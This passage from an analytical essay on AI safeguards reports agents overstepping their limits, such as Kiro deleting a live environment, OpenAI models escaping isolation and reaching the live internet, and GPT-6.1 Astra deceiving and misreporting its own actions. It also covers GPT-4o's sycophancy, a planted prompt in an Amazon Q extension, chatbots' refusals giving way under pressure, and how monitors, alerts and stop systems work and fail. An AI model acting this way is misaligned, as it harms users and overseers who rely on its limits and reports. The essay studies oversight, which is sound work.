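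Regular reviews would give managers the feedback they lack. Based on Rasmussen's account of drift, we would expect busy organisations to postpone these reviews, because the only visible result of a successful one may be a complaint from someone who has lost access.

Agents make the old problem of excess permissions more serious. For example, an engineer's roles might allow 400 actions, of which the engineer uses 60 in normal work (the figures are invented). Training, habit and fear of blame keep the engineer away from most of the other 340. If the engineer starts an agent to do a job that needs five actions, the agent inherits all 400 and may try any that seem to lead to a solution. The number of unneeded actions has risen from 340 to 395, although nobody has changed a setting.

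A company can prevent this by giving agents their own limit:

G(agent) = G(engineer) ∩ L

A company can limit its agents to a list of allowed actions. If deleting live systems is not on the list, an agent cannot delete one, however broad the engineer's role is. Somebody still has to write the list and keep it short, so it can grow in the same way as the role.

### The Amazon Web Services interruption

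In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Amazon had launched Kiro in July 2025 to write code, and the agent can also change running systems. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. According to that account, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

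TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that, according to a newspaper's sources, the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but their changes did not go through the usual approval. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to a role with the wrong settings, which it described as "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that the region was one of two in mainland China,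 and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it otherwise. But the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated an environment | Neither confirmed nor denied the deletion |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | A misconfigured role |
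| Part played by AI | Central | A coincidence |
| Other incidents | At least one more | A second event affecting AWS is "entirely false" |

Some of these differences are matters of emphasis. A 13-hour failure of one spending tool in one region is long for the people who use that tool but trivial for AWS as a whole. Both sides agree that engineers were using an agent and that the permissions were too broad, which are the facts that matter most for access control.

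Accounts conflict on the number of incidents. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links the second one to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon denied that a second event "impacted AWS", but there could still have been an incident elsewhere in the company or one that customers did not notice. Its spokesperson had also told TechRadar that AWS added safeguards "following these events". The plural is weak evidence of a second incident and does not settle the matter, and the internal report that the newspaper's sources relied on is not public.

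### Whether "user error" explains anything

Amazon argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool or manual action". An engineer with the same role did have permission to type the same command, but the argument is less convincing about how likely that was. An engineer asked to fix a fault in a live spending tool would probably look for a smaller repair before deleting anything, whereas the agent went straight to deletion, if the newspaper's sources are right.

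The interruption therefore seems to have had two necessary causes, a role that was too broad and a poor choice by the agent. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent proposed. If the agent had chosen better, the role would still have been too broad, and nobody would have noticed. Amazon's explanation includes only the broad role. Fixing the role is still the better repair, because one correct setting blocks the same bad choice by any person or program, while no developer can yet guarantee an agent's judgement.

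Blaming "user error" also ends the inquiry too early, as crash investigations once did when they blamed the pilot. The engineer may not have designed the role, and Amazon did not say in its statement who did, how long the settings had been wrong or who should have checked them. Amazon's remedy was to make peer review mandatory for production access, which implies that some staff could previously reach live systems without a second person's agreement. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget in *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers "should generally not have the ability to run commands in production regardless".

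Amazon's leaders had set a goal that 80% of developers use AI tools every week, and were tracking adoption closely. There is no evidence that the goal caused the December interruption, but employees under such a goal have a reason to hand more work to an agent and no comparable reason to narrow the permissions the agent inherits. Developers at other companies also sometimes let AI-generated code through unchecked. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool and so has an interest in the result, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

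In March 2026 Amazon's main shopping site had a six-hour outage, one of several recent failures. The company responded by requiring senior staff to approve code changes, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

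That last explanation is better than "user error" alone, because it attributes the spread of a mistake to a fault in the company's systems. The deletion is more worrying, because a company that removes AI from its incident records whenever a person also made a mistake cannot find out how often AI and human error together cause trouble. Amazon has described its new review rules but has not published results. The March outage is little evidence of how well the earlier rules worked, because Amazon had introduced them for AWS and not for the shop.

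### Skipped reviews and open doors

At xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, staff could bypass the review of changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. Changing one sentence of the prompt can affect every conversation. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated replies on the social network X. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised modification, acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review of prompt changes, and promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

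A review that employees can skip works only while everyone chooses to follow it. Ordinary software for managing code can enforce the review by refusing any change that a second person hasn't approved, so xAI's organisational problem had a well-known technical remedy. Both changes reached the public without the review, though they may have got through different gaps, and the first gave the company three months' warning of the second.

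Wrong settings can also let outsiders in. In 2025 someone planted a malicious prompt in an extension that connects Amazon Q to a popular code editor. An AI may follow the instructions in a planted prompt as if they came from its user. According to TechTarget, AWS attributed the incident to "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the settings of the system that builds the software, meaning that the token had permissions it did not need. Those extra permissions belonged to a program that no employee used directly, so nobody was likely to notice them during ordinary work.

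In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database contained users' chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. The database software could have required a password, so the fault lay entirely in how someone had set it up. Anyone could have found the fault over the internet, including DeepSeek itself.

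### Safeguards that run in some products and not in others

Even a correctly configured safeguard protects only the places where it runs. Its coverage is the share of a company's products, interfaces and internal uses in which someone has switched it on. If a company offers a model through several interfaces, the overall protection is

P = u₁e₁ + u₂e₂ + … + uₙeₙ

where each u is the share of use that passes through one interface and each e is the share of harmful outputs that the safeguard prevents there. Suppose a filter stops 90% of wrong answers on a company's website and does not run in its application programming interface (API), which other firms use to build the model into their own products. If 70% of questions come through the website, the filter stops 63% of wrong answers overall. If only 30% do, it stops 27%. A company that tests the filter on its website will report 90% in both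 cases.

A dispute about coverage arose before the American midterm elections in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven AI services in 63 closely contested races. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters ask. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten.

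Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR, the American public radio network. Anthropic's spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had used an API for part of the work. The nonprofit answered that its internal check had found Claude's API and website responses comparable.

If Anthropic is right, the study overstates the errors on Claude's own website, but voters who use other companies' apps built on Claude may get weaker protection without knowing it. If the nonprofit is right, the website's extra safeguards made little difference to the answers, and extending them to the API would not help much. Anthropic also said it had recently updated the default instructions on its website to improve Claude's responses to requests for voting advice. Those instructions are part of the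 website, so an app that uses the API would probably not benefit unless its developer wrote similar ones.

NPR found a different kind of failure when its reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, in which the reporters often said they were "in a hurry", every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates for some of the voters the reporters were impersonating. The refusals were switched on but failed under mild pressure. This is a technical weakness, and extending the same refusals to more products would not fix it.

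Coverage can also vary by language. From September, the nonprofit's researchers also asked four of their questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For questions about voting, 32% of the Spanish responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Refusals don't mislead Spanish-speaking voters, but they leave them without information they need, such as deadlines.

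### OpenAI's research systems

Companies have a reason to protect the products that customers use. Their internal research systems get less attention, although the models there are newer and have had less safety training. OpenAI had two serious failures in its internal research systems in 2026.

The first incident happened in July, while OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. This is a sensible reason to switch a safeguard off, but safety then depends entirely on the safeguards that remain. The models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

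The second failure, on 20 September, began in a more ordinary training task involving web searches. The agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety case, its evidence-based argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

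The first assumption was false, but the second was true. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after detection. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers.

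The September gap resembles Amazon's misconfigured role. In both cases, the restrictions would have worked with the right settings, but an agent used an opening that people had either not noticed or not used. Incidents at two companies cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a dormant mistake in a company's settings becomes more dangerous once agents work inside its systems.

*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the new rule in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company's protections change as a model moves towards release.

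| Stage | Where the model runs | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems, with no internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolated systems | Training the model to behave as intended, software that blocks dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Public release | Products for individuals and organisations | The same training and blocking software, with investigation of misuse afterwards |

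According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on research. The models have not finished their safety training or review. Researchers sometimes run far larger setups than any customer does, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

The middle stage, internal use, deserves as much attention because the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes the move to this stage as a major change in risk, and it relies on monitoring to catch a model that sends confidential data to the wrong place. Least privilege matters most here, since monitoring must cover every permission the model has.

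Outside testers found in 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company has since extended monitoring from only the highest-risk runs to all use of its Astra model. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, monitoring half of a company's model use would add 10% to its computing bill. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it now monitors.

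The cost of monitoring gives companies a strong reason to leave gaps. Monitoring only the riskiest work is a reasonable way to save money if staff can tell in advance which work that is. The September failure began in a search exercise, not a hacking test, which suggests that staff often can't tell.

### Safer defaults

There is little evidence that remedies for these failures reduce harm. Companies have mostly published descriptions of new controls, along with a few figures for speed and cost.

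OpenAI's stopping system is the best-documented example of a safe default, a setting that protects people when nobody acts. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. When staff or monitoring software order a job to stop, its output ends within 35 seconds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends the job's identifying number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay arises because that software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

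This system depends less on people than the usual arrangement does. The check sits in the shared infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the infrastructure refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. This automatic refusal applies to every research job with a frontier model, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The company's public services already ran on a more centralised system with ways to shut a model down, which fits the pattern of customers' products getting protection first.

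The new figure of 35 seconds is measured from the order to stop, while the two and a half hours in September includes the time people took to decide, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI has separately addressed part of that delay by automatically stopping the job when it detects that a model has reached the internet. For less clear-cut alarms, someone still has to decide.

Refusing by default also means that a fault in Control Room can halt legitimate research across the company, and a team that loses a day's work may ask for an exemption. Exemptions would build up for the same reason that broad roles do. Kiro's request for authorisation was also a safe default, but users could configure which actions it applied to, and it did not prevent the December interruption. Safe defaults last longer if changing them requires a second person and the change expires after a set time.

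### Automatic checks and an inventory

Software can look for excess permissions by comparing the permissions an identity has with those it has used. Any that it has not used in the past 90 days are candidates for removal. For example, if an engineer has 400 permissions and has used about 60 of them in that time, the list would contain about 340. A person should still review the list, because some permissions are for emergencies. An engineer may restore a backup only once in three years, and an automatic rule would remove that permission before it was needed. The comparison also cannot detect a permission that an agent uses regularly but should never have had.

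Other mistakes are easier to catch. A company can scan its own internet addresses every day for databases that open without a password, which would have found DeepSeek's before an outsider did. It can reject any token whose permissions exceed a written list for that job. Software could catch a prompt change like those at xAI by comparing a hash of the live chatbot's prompt with the hash of the last approved version. A mismatch would raise an alarm no matter how the employee had bypassed the review. These checks need few resources, but someone has to receive the alarm and have the authority to reverse the change.

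The equivalent remedy for gaps in coverage is an inventory of every product, interface and internal use of a model, recording which safeguards run there, who is responsible for each, and when someone last tested it. Testing the safeguards matters more than listing them. Each week, staff could send a harmless example that the safeguard should block through every interface, which would reveal a filter that an update had switched off. Control Room's list of research jobs gives OpenAI part of such an inventory, which staff need because they cannot monitor or stop a job they don't know about.

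*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Such a document can list every assumption the run's safety depends on. OpenAI had written down the assumption that failed in September, so documentation alone would not have prevented the incident. The company now tests that assumption directly by having its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolated systems.

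Outsiders would benefit from a shorter public version of the inventory. If Anthropic had published a list of which election safeguards run on its website and which run in its API, the nonprofit's researchers could have chosen the right interface for each question. Developers who build voting tools on Claude would also have known which protections they had to supply themselves.

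## Human approval of alerts, agent actions and model releases

Many safeguards leave the last decision to a person. A reviewer decides whether a flagged conversation is dangerous, a programmer approves or refuses an AI agent's next command, and managers decide whether a new model is ready for release. Sorting incident reports and approving a colleague's system changes also depend on someone who looks closely and can refuse. Evidence from hospitals, laboratories and software companies suggests that people review requests badly when the requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Release decisions are much rarer, but managers can still give a warning less weight than more favourable evidence.

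### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a city uses an AI system to identify tenants who no longer qualify for housing benefit, and an official must approve each decision to stop payments. The official needs time to read the file, the skill to understand it, and the authority to block the decision rather than just comment on it. They also need information that the system did not select, because the system's summary may leave out a payslip that shows the tenant still qualifies.

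Officials must also be able to refuse approval without taking on extra work or looking less productive. If approval takes one click, refusal takes a written explanation, and the city counts how many cases each official closes, then every refusal makes the official look slower. This discourages refusals even though no rule forbids them.

The employer controls most of these conditions, so a failure to meet them is usually organisational. There can also be technical limits on the information an approver has. An agent may take a long series of steps that each look harmless but together do something its user never wanted. In an account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI recommends asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. A person who sees one request at a time can't answer the first question, even with plenty of time.

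### How many alerts people can read

Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than people can read. Suppose a chatbot has a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented, but a low rate of real harm is typical.

real alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

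The company gets about 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90, fewer than 1%, are real. At three minutes each, reading them all takes about 504 hours, which is a day's work for 63 full-time reviewers. Ten reviewers could read 1,600 a day. If they chose alerts at random, they would reach about 14 of the real cases.

The table shows how different improvements to the monitor would change this result.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Reviewers needed | Real cases that ten reviewers reach |
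|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,089 | 63 | 14 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,099 | 63 | 16 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,090 | 7 | 90 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,080 | 7 | 80 |

A perfect detection rate would add only two cases, because the reviewers would still have to read through the false alarms. Cutting false alarms by 90% would let them read every alert. With only ten reviewers, the company should accept a monitor that misses twice as many harmful sessions if it raises far fewer false alarms.

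Developers of real monitors face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check reduced that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 6.6% and 17% figures are imprecise because they come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

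A company can also sort alerts by apparent severity, which should help reviewers find more real cases than reading at random. Or it can tell reviewers to work faster. At 30 seconds per alert, the ten reviewers in the example could open 9,600 alerts, including about 86 of the real ones. If they recognised only one in six real cases at that speed, they would still catch about 14. The company could truthfully report that people had reviewed 95% of alerts, even though the faster reviews provided no extra protection.

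Ordinary measures of accuracy would not reveal that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, because someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, a company has to add known dangerous cases to the queue without telling them and count how many they catch.

### Why people stop looking

Hospitals have struggled for decades to keep doctors attentive to safety warnings. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drug interactions, and doctors can override the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many overrides are sensible. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for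 years. But doctors who see many irrelevant warnings learn to dismiss warnings quickly, and the important ones look much like the rest. This loss of attention is called alert fatigue.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's judgement. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had none. Those with the aid were worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Someone who approves an agent's actions is vulnerable both to this bias and to alert fatigue, which makes people ignore a machine's warnings.

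The most detailed recent figures come from Claude Code, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic had earlier found that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a careful person would also approve a harmless command. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Plans are less frequent and easier to judge than single commands, although a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

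Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

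The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they were working in a test environment where a mistake could not destroy their own work. Engineers responsible for a live system might do much better. The decline over a session could also be partly due to differences between people, if those who clicked through quickly saw more requests. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the automatic check the default and says the change helps customers produce more code. Even so, the 13.6% rate could be wrong by a wide margin and these requests would still not be a strong safeguard.

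Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Removing requests lets users work with fewer interruptions, and they rarely see what those requests would have prevented.

Anthropic's results from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so some of the difference may reflect who uses each mode.

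In the experiment, people stopped only 6 dangerous commands that the automatic check had allowed, so adding a person's approval to every request would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. But a person may examine requests properly if software handles the routine ones and leaves only a few difficult ones. Claude Code works partly this way, returning to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

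### Laws that require human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to supervise automated decisions. Green argued that people generally cannot do what these policies ask, because they have trouble judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. Requiring their approval can then make matters worse by legitimising a flawed system. In the housing example, the city could answer every complaint by pointing out that an official had approved the decision. The official would then take the blame instead of the people who bought the system and set the workload.

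Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the official overseeing the algorithm. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

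Defenders of the Act can reply that these rules answer much of Green's criticism, because they require more than a person's presence and cover most of the conditions that the housing official needs. The rules are less specific about time and about penalties for refusing. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a deployer could train its staff about automation bias, give them a stop button and still send them hundreds of cases an hour, too many to read carefully.

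In another reply, *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued that people in automated systems have purposes besides correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating the affected person with dignity or taking responsibility for the result. A housing official who catches few mistakes may still be worth having if tenants can speak to someone who understands their situation. But this argument supports requiring human contact more than it supports the claim that human approval makes the system accurate, and lawmakers should specify whether they want contact or accuracy.

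Green's demand for evidence is the most useful part of the argument, because organisations can meet it with few resources. Before relying on officials to check benefit decisions, a city could follow Anthropic's experiment by putting known errors into the queue and counting how many the officials catch. If they caught about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the city would have good reason to redesign the process before requiring more signatures.

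### Alerts that nobody resolves in time

That redesign can include changing what happens when a person does nothing. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced tools to alert its safety, security and research teams to suspicious behaviour during training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff must pause the run or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

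A month later, staff still took two and a half hours to stop the training job that reached the live internet on 20 September. Perhaps they first judged the alert harmless, or the procedure did not cover that job, or nobody followed the procedure. A written time limit helps only if someone enforces it when staff are unsure what an alert means.

OpenAI proposed a stronger version eight days later. Under the guidelines summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This would help if an alert arrived while everyone was asleep, but it would probably not have stopped the September job, because a person had already begun to review it. Deciding what an alert means can take hours after someone acknowledges it, so an automatic deadline for the decision would protect more than one for the acknowledgement.

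Automatic pauses also work only if false alarms are rare. If a monitor stopped legitimate research several times a day, researchers would press for a higher alert threshold or learn to acknowledge alerts without reading them.

### The GPT-4o update

Human approval can fail even for model releases, which should suit human judgement better than permission requests do. Release decisions are rare and involve several experienced people, who usually have days or weeks to decide. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after some of its own testers had felt something was wrong.

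OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from early use that the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

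OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a release, but focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Experts talked to the model at length in what the company called "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

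The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. That is a fair reading, but OpenAI reports that the experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If testers often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, blocking every such update would be like using a monitor that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI has not published how often testers' unease proves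 unfounded.

The favourable metrics were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which OpenAI thinks helped to make the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. Users tend to rate a flattering model highly, so the tests were likely to miss the fault that the training had encouraged. The experts' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on user ratings.

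Most of this failure was organisational. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not made that work part of its release process, so it did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch. It had evaluations for deception and false statements, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases. The testers were skilled enough to sense a problem, but they had no measurement to support their doubts, and no rule gave those doubts weight in the release decision.

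OpenAI promised to change the rule so that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measures or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, an extra trial with users who volunteered to give feedback.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

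On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It showed high levels of what OpenAI considered deception and would go beyond its task without checking with the user.

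Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). It did not always report its actions accurately. The newspaper did not identify the evaluations.

This warning had several advantages over the one in 2025. It came from tests, identified a specific fault and compared the model with an earlier one. OpenAI had also since committed to treating deception as a reason to block a launch. Anyone who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to argue against the company's own measurements, whereas in April 2025 the measurements had supported release.

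OpenAI had said it would act on testers' doubts even when evaluation results looked good. The 2026 decision on GPT-6.1 Astra did not test this most demanding part of its promise, because some of the results were bad. A better test would be a model that passed its evaluations but was held back because experienced people distrusted it.

OpenAI has described one case that comes closer, in which it paused staff use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents revealed problems that its earlier evaluations had missed. It then used those incidents to write harder tests, and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. In this case, evidence from use outweighed favourable test results. But an incident that staff can examine step by step is easier to act on than a tester's feeling, so the case only partly tests the promise.

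Events outside the tests may also have influenced the decision. By September, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's leaders had called for slower development, and Altman had supported the idea. Another incident involving a deceptive model would have been especially damaging. Shelving the model still had a downside for OpenAI, since the announcement came a day before its annual developer conference. The published evidence doesn't show how much of the decision was due to better rules and how much to the summer's events. This matters because a rule that managers follow would still apply if public pressure faded.

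### Reviews before staff use and public release

OpenAI now requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests a model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, before employees can use it in their ordinary work. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of work with Codex, the company's programming agent, to see how the model tends to behave.

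The company also tests how easy a model is to monitor. A model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to supervise than one that cheats without writing anything down. The test checks whether the people who later supervise the model will have enough information, which most approval processes assume.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and automated attacks on the model and publishes results in a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use again to see whether the model's underlying behaviour has changed. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI learned what it needed to know from the public after release. Using employees' experience as evidence lets it learn some of this earlier.

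The reviews matter only if somebody can act on a bad result. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

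The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended ending the leaders' power to override the advisory group, and assessing risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. The tests before staff use partly meet the second recommendation. The first is harder to judge, because an advisory group with the final word could stop a dangerous release that executives wanted, but might also hesitate to issue warnings if each one automatically halted a major product. At a minimum, leaders who reject the group's recommendation could have to give the board written reasons.

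Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, cites court testimony from the board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. This is better evidence than an organisation chart because it shows that people with the power to object have done so.

OpenAI's September guidelines propose that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each be able to veto a training run. Managers responsible for a run would also be judged on its safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews. A manager who stops a risky run could then get credit for it, which addresses the penalty for refusing. But managers could also play down incidents if the review counts incidents against them, so the company should reward prompt reporting too.

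Several vetoes provide less protection than their number suggests if everyone reads the same document. Suppose each of three managers has a 40% chance of objecting to an unsafe run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 78%

If all three rely on the same misleading summary, the chance may stay close to 40%. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had a similar problem, because the contradictory data had disappeared from the presentation before it reached them. At least one manager with a veto should therefore see the raw results or talk to the people who ran the tests.

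OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. One argument for the change, given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that warnings sent to a central team may be filed instead of acted on. Specialists who work alongside product teams may hear about problems sooner and get them fixed more easily, but they may also find it harder to refuse a release their immediate colleagues have spent months preparing. The change could help or hurt, depending on whether the specialists still report to someone outside the product team.

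### What outsiders cannot know

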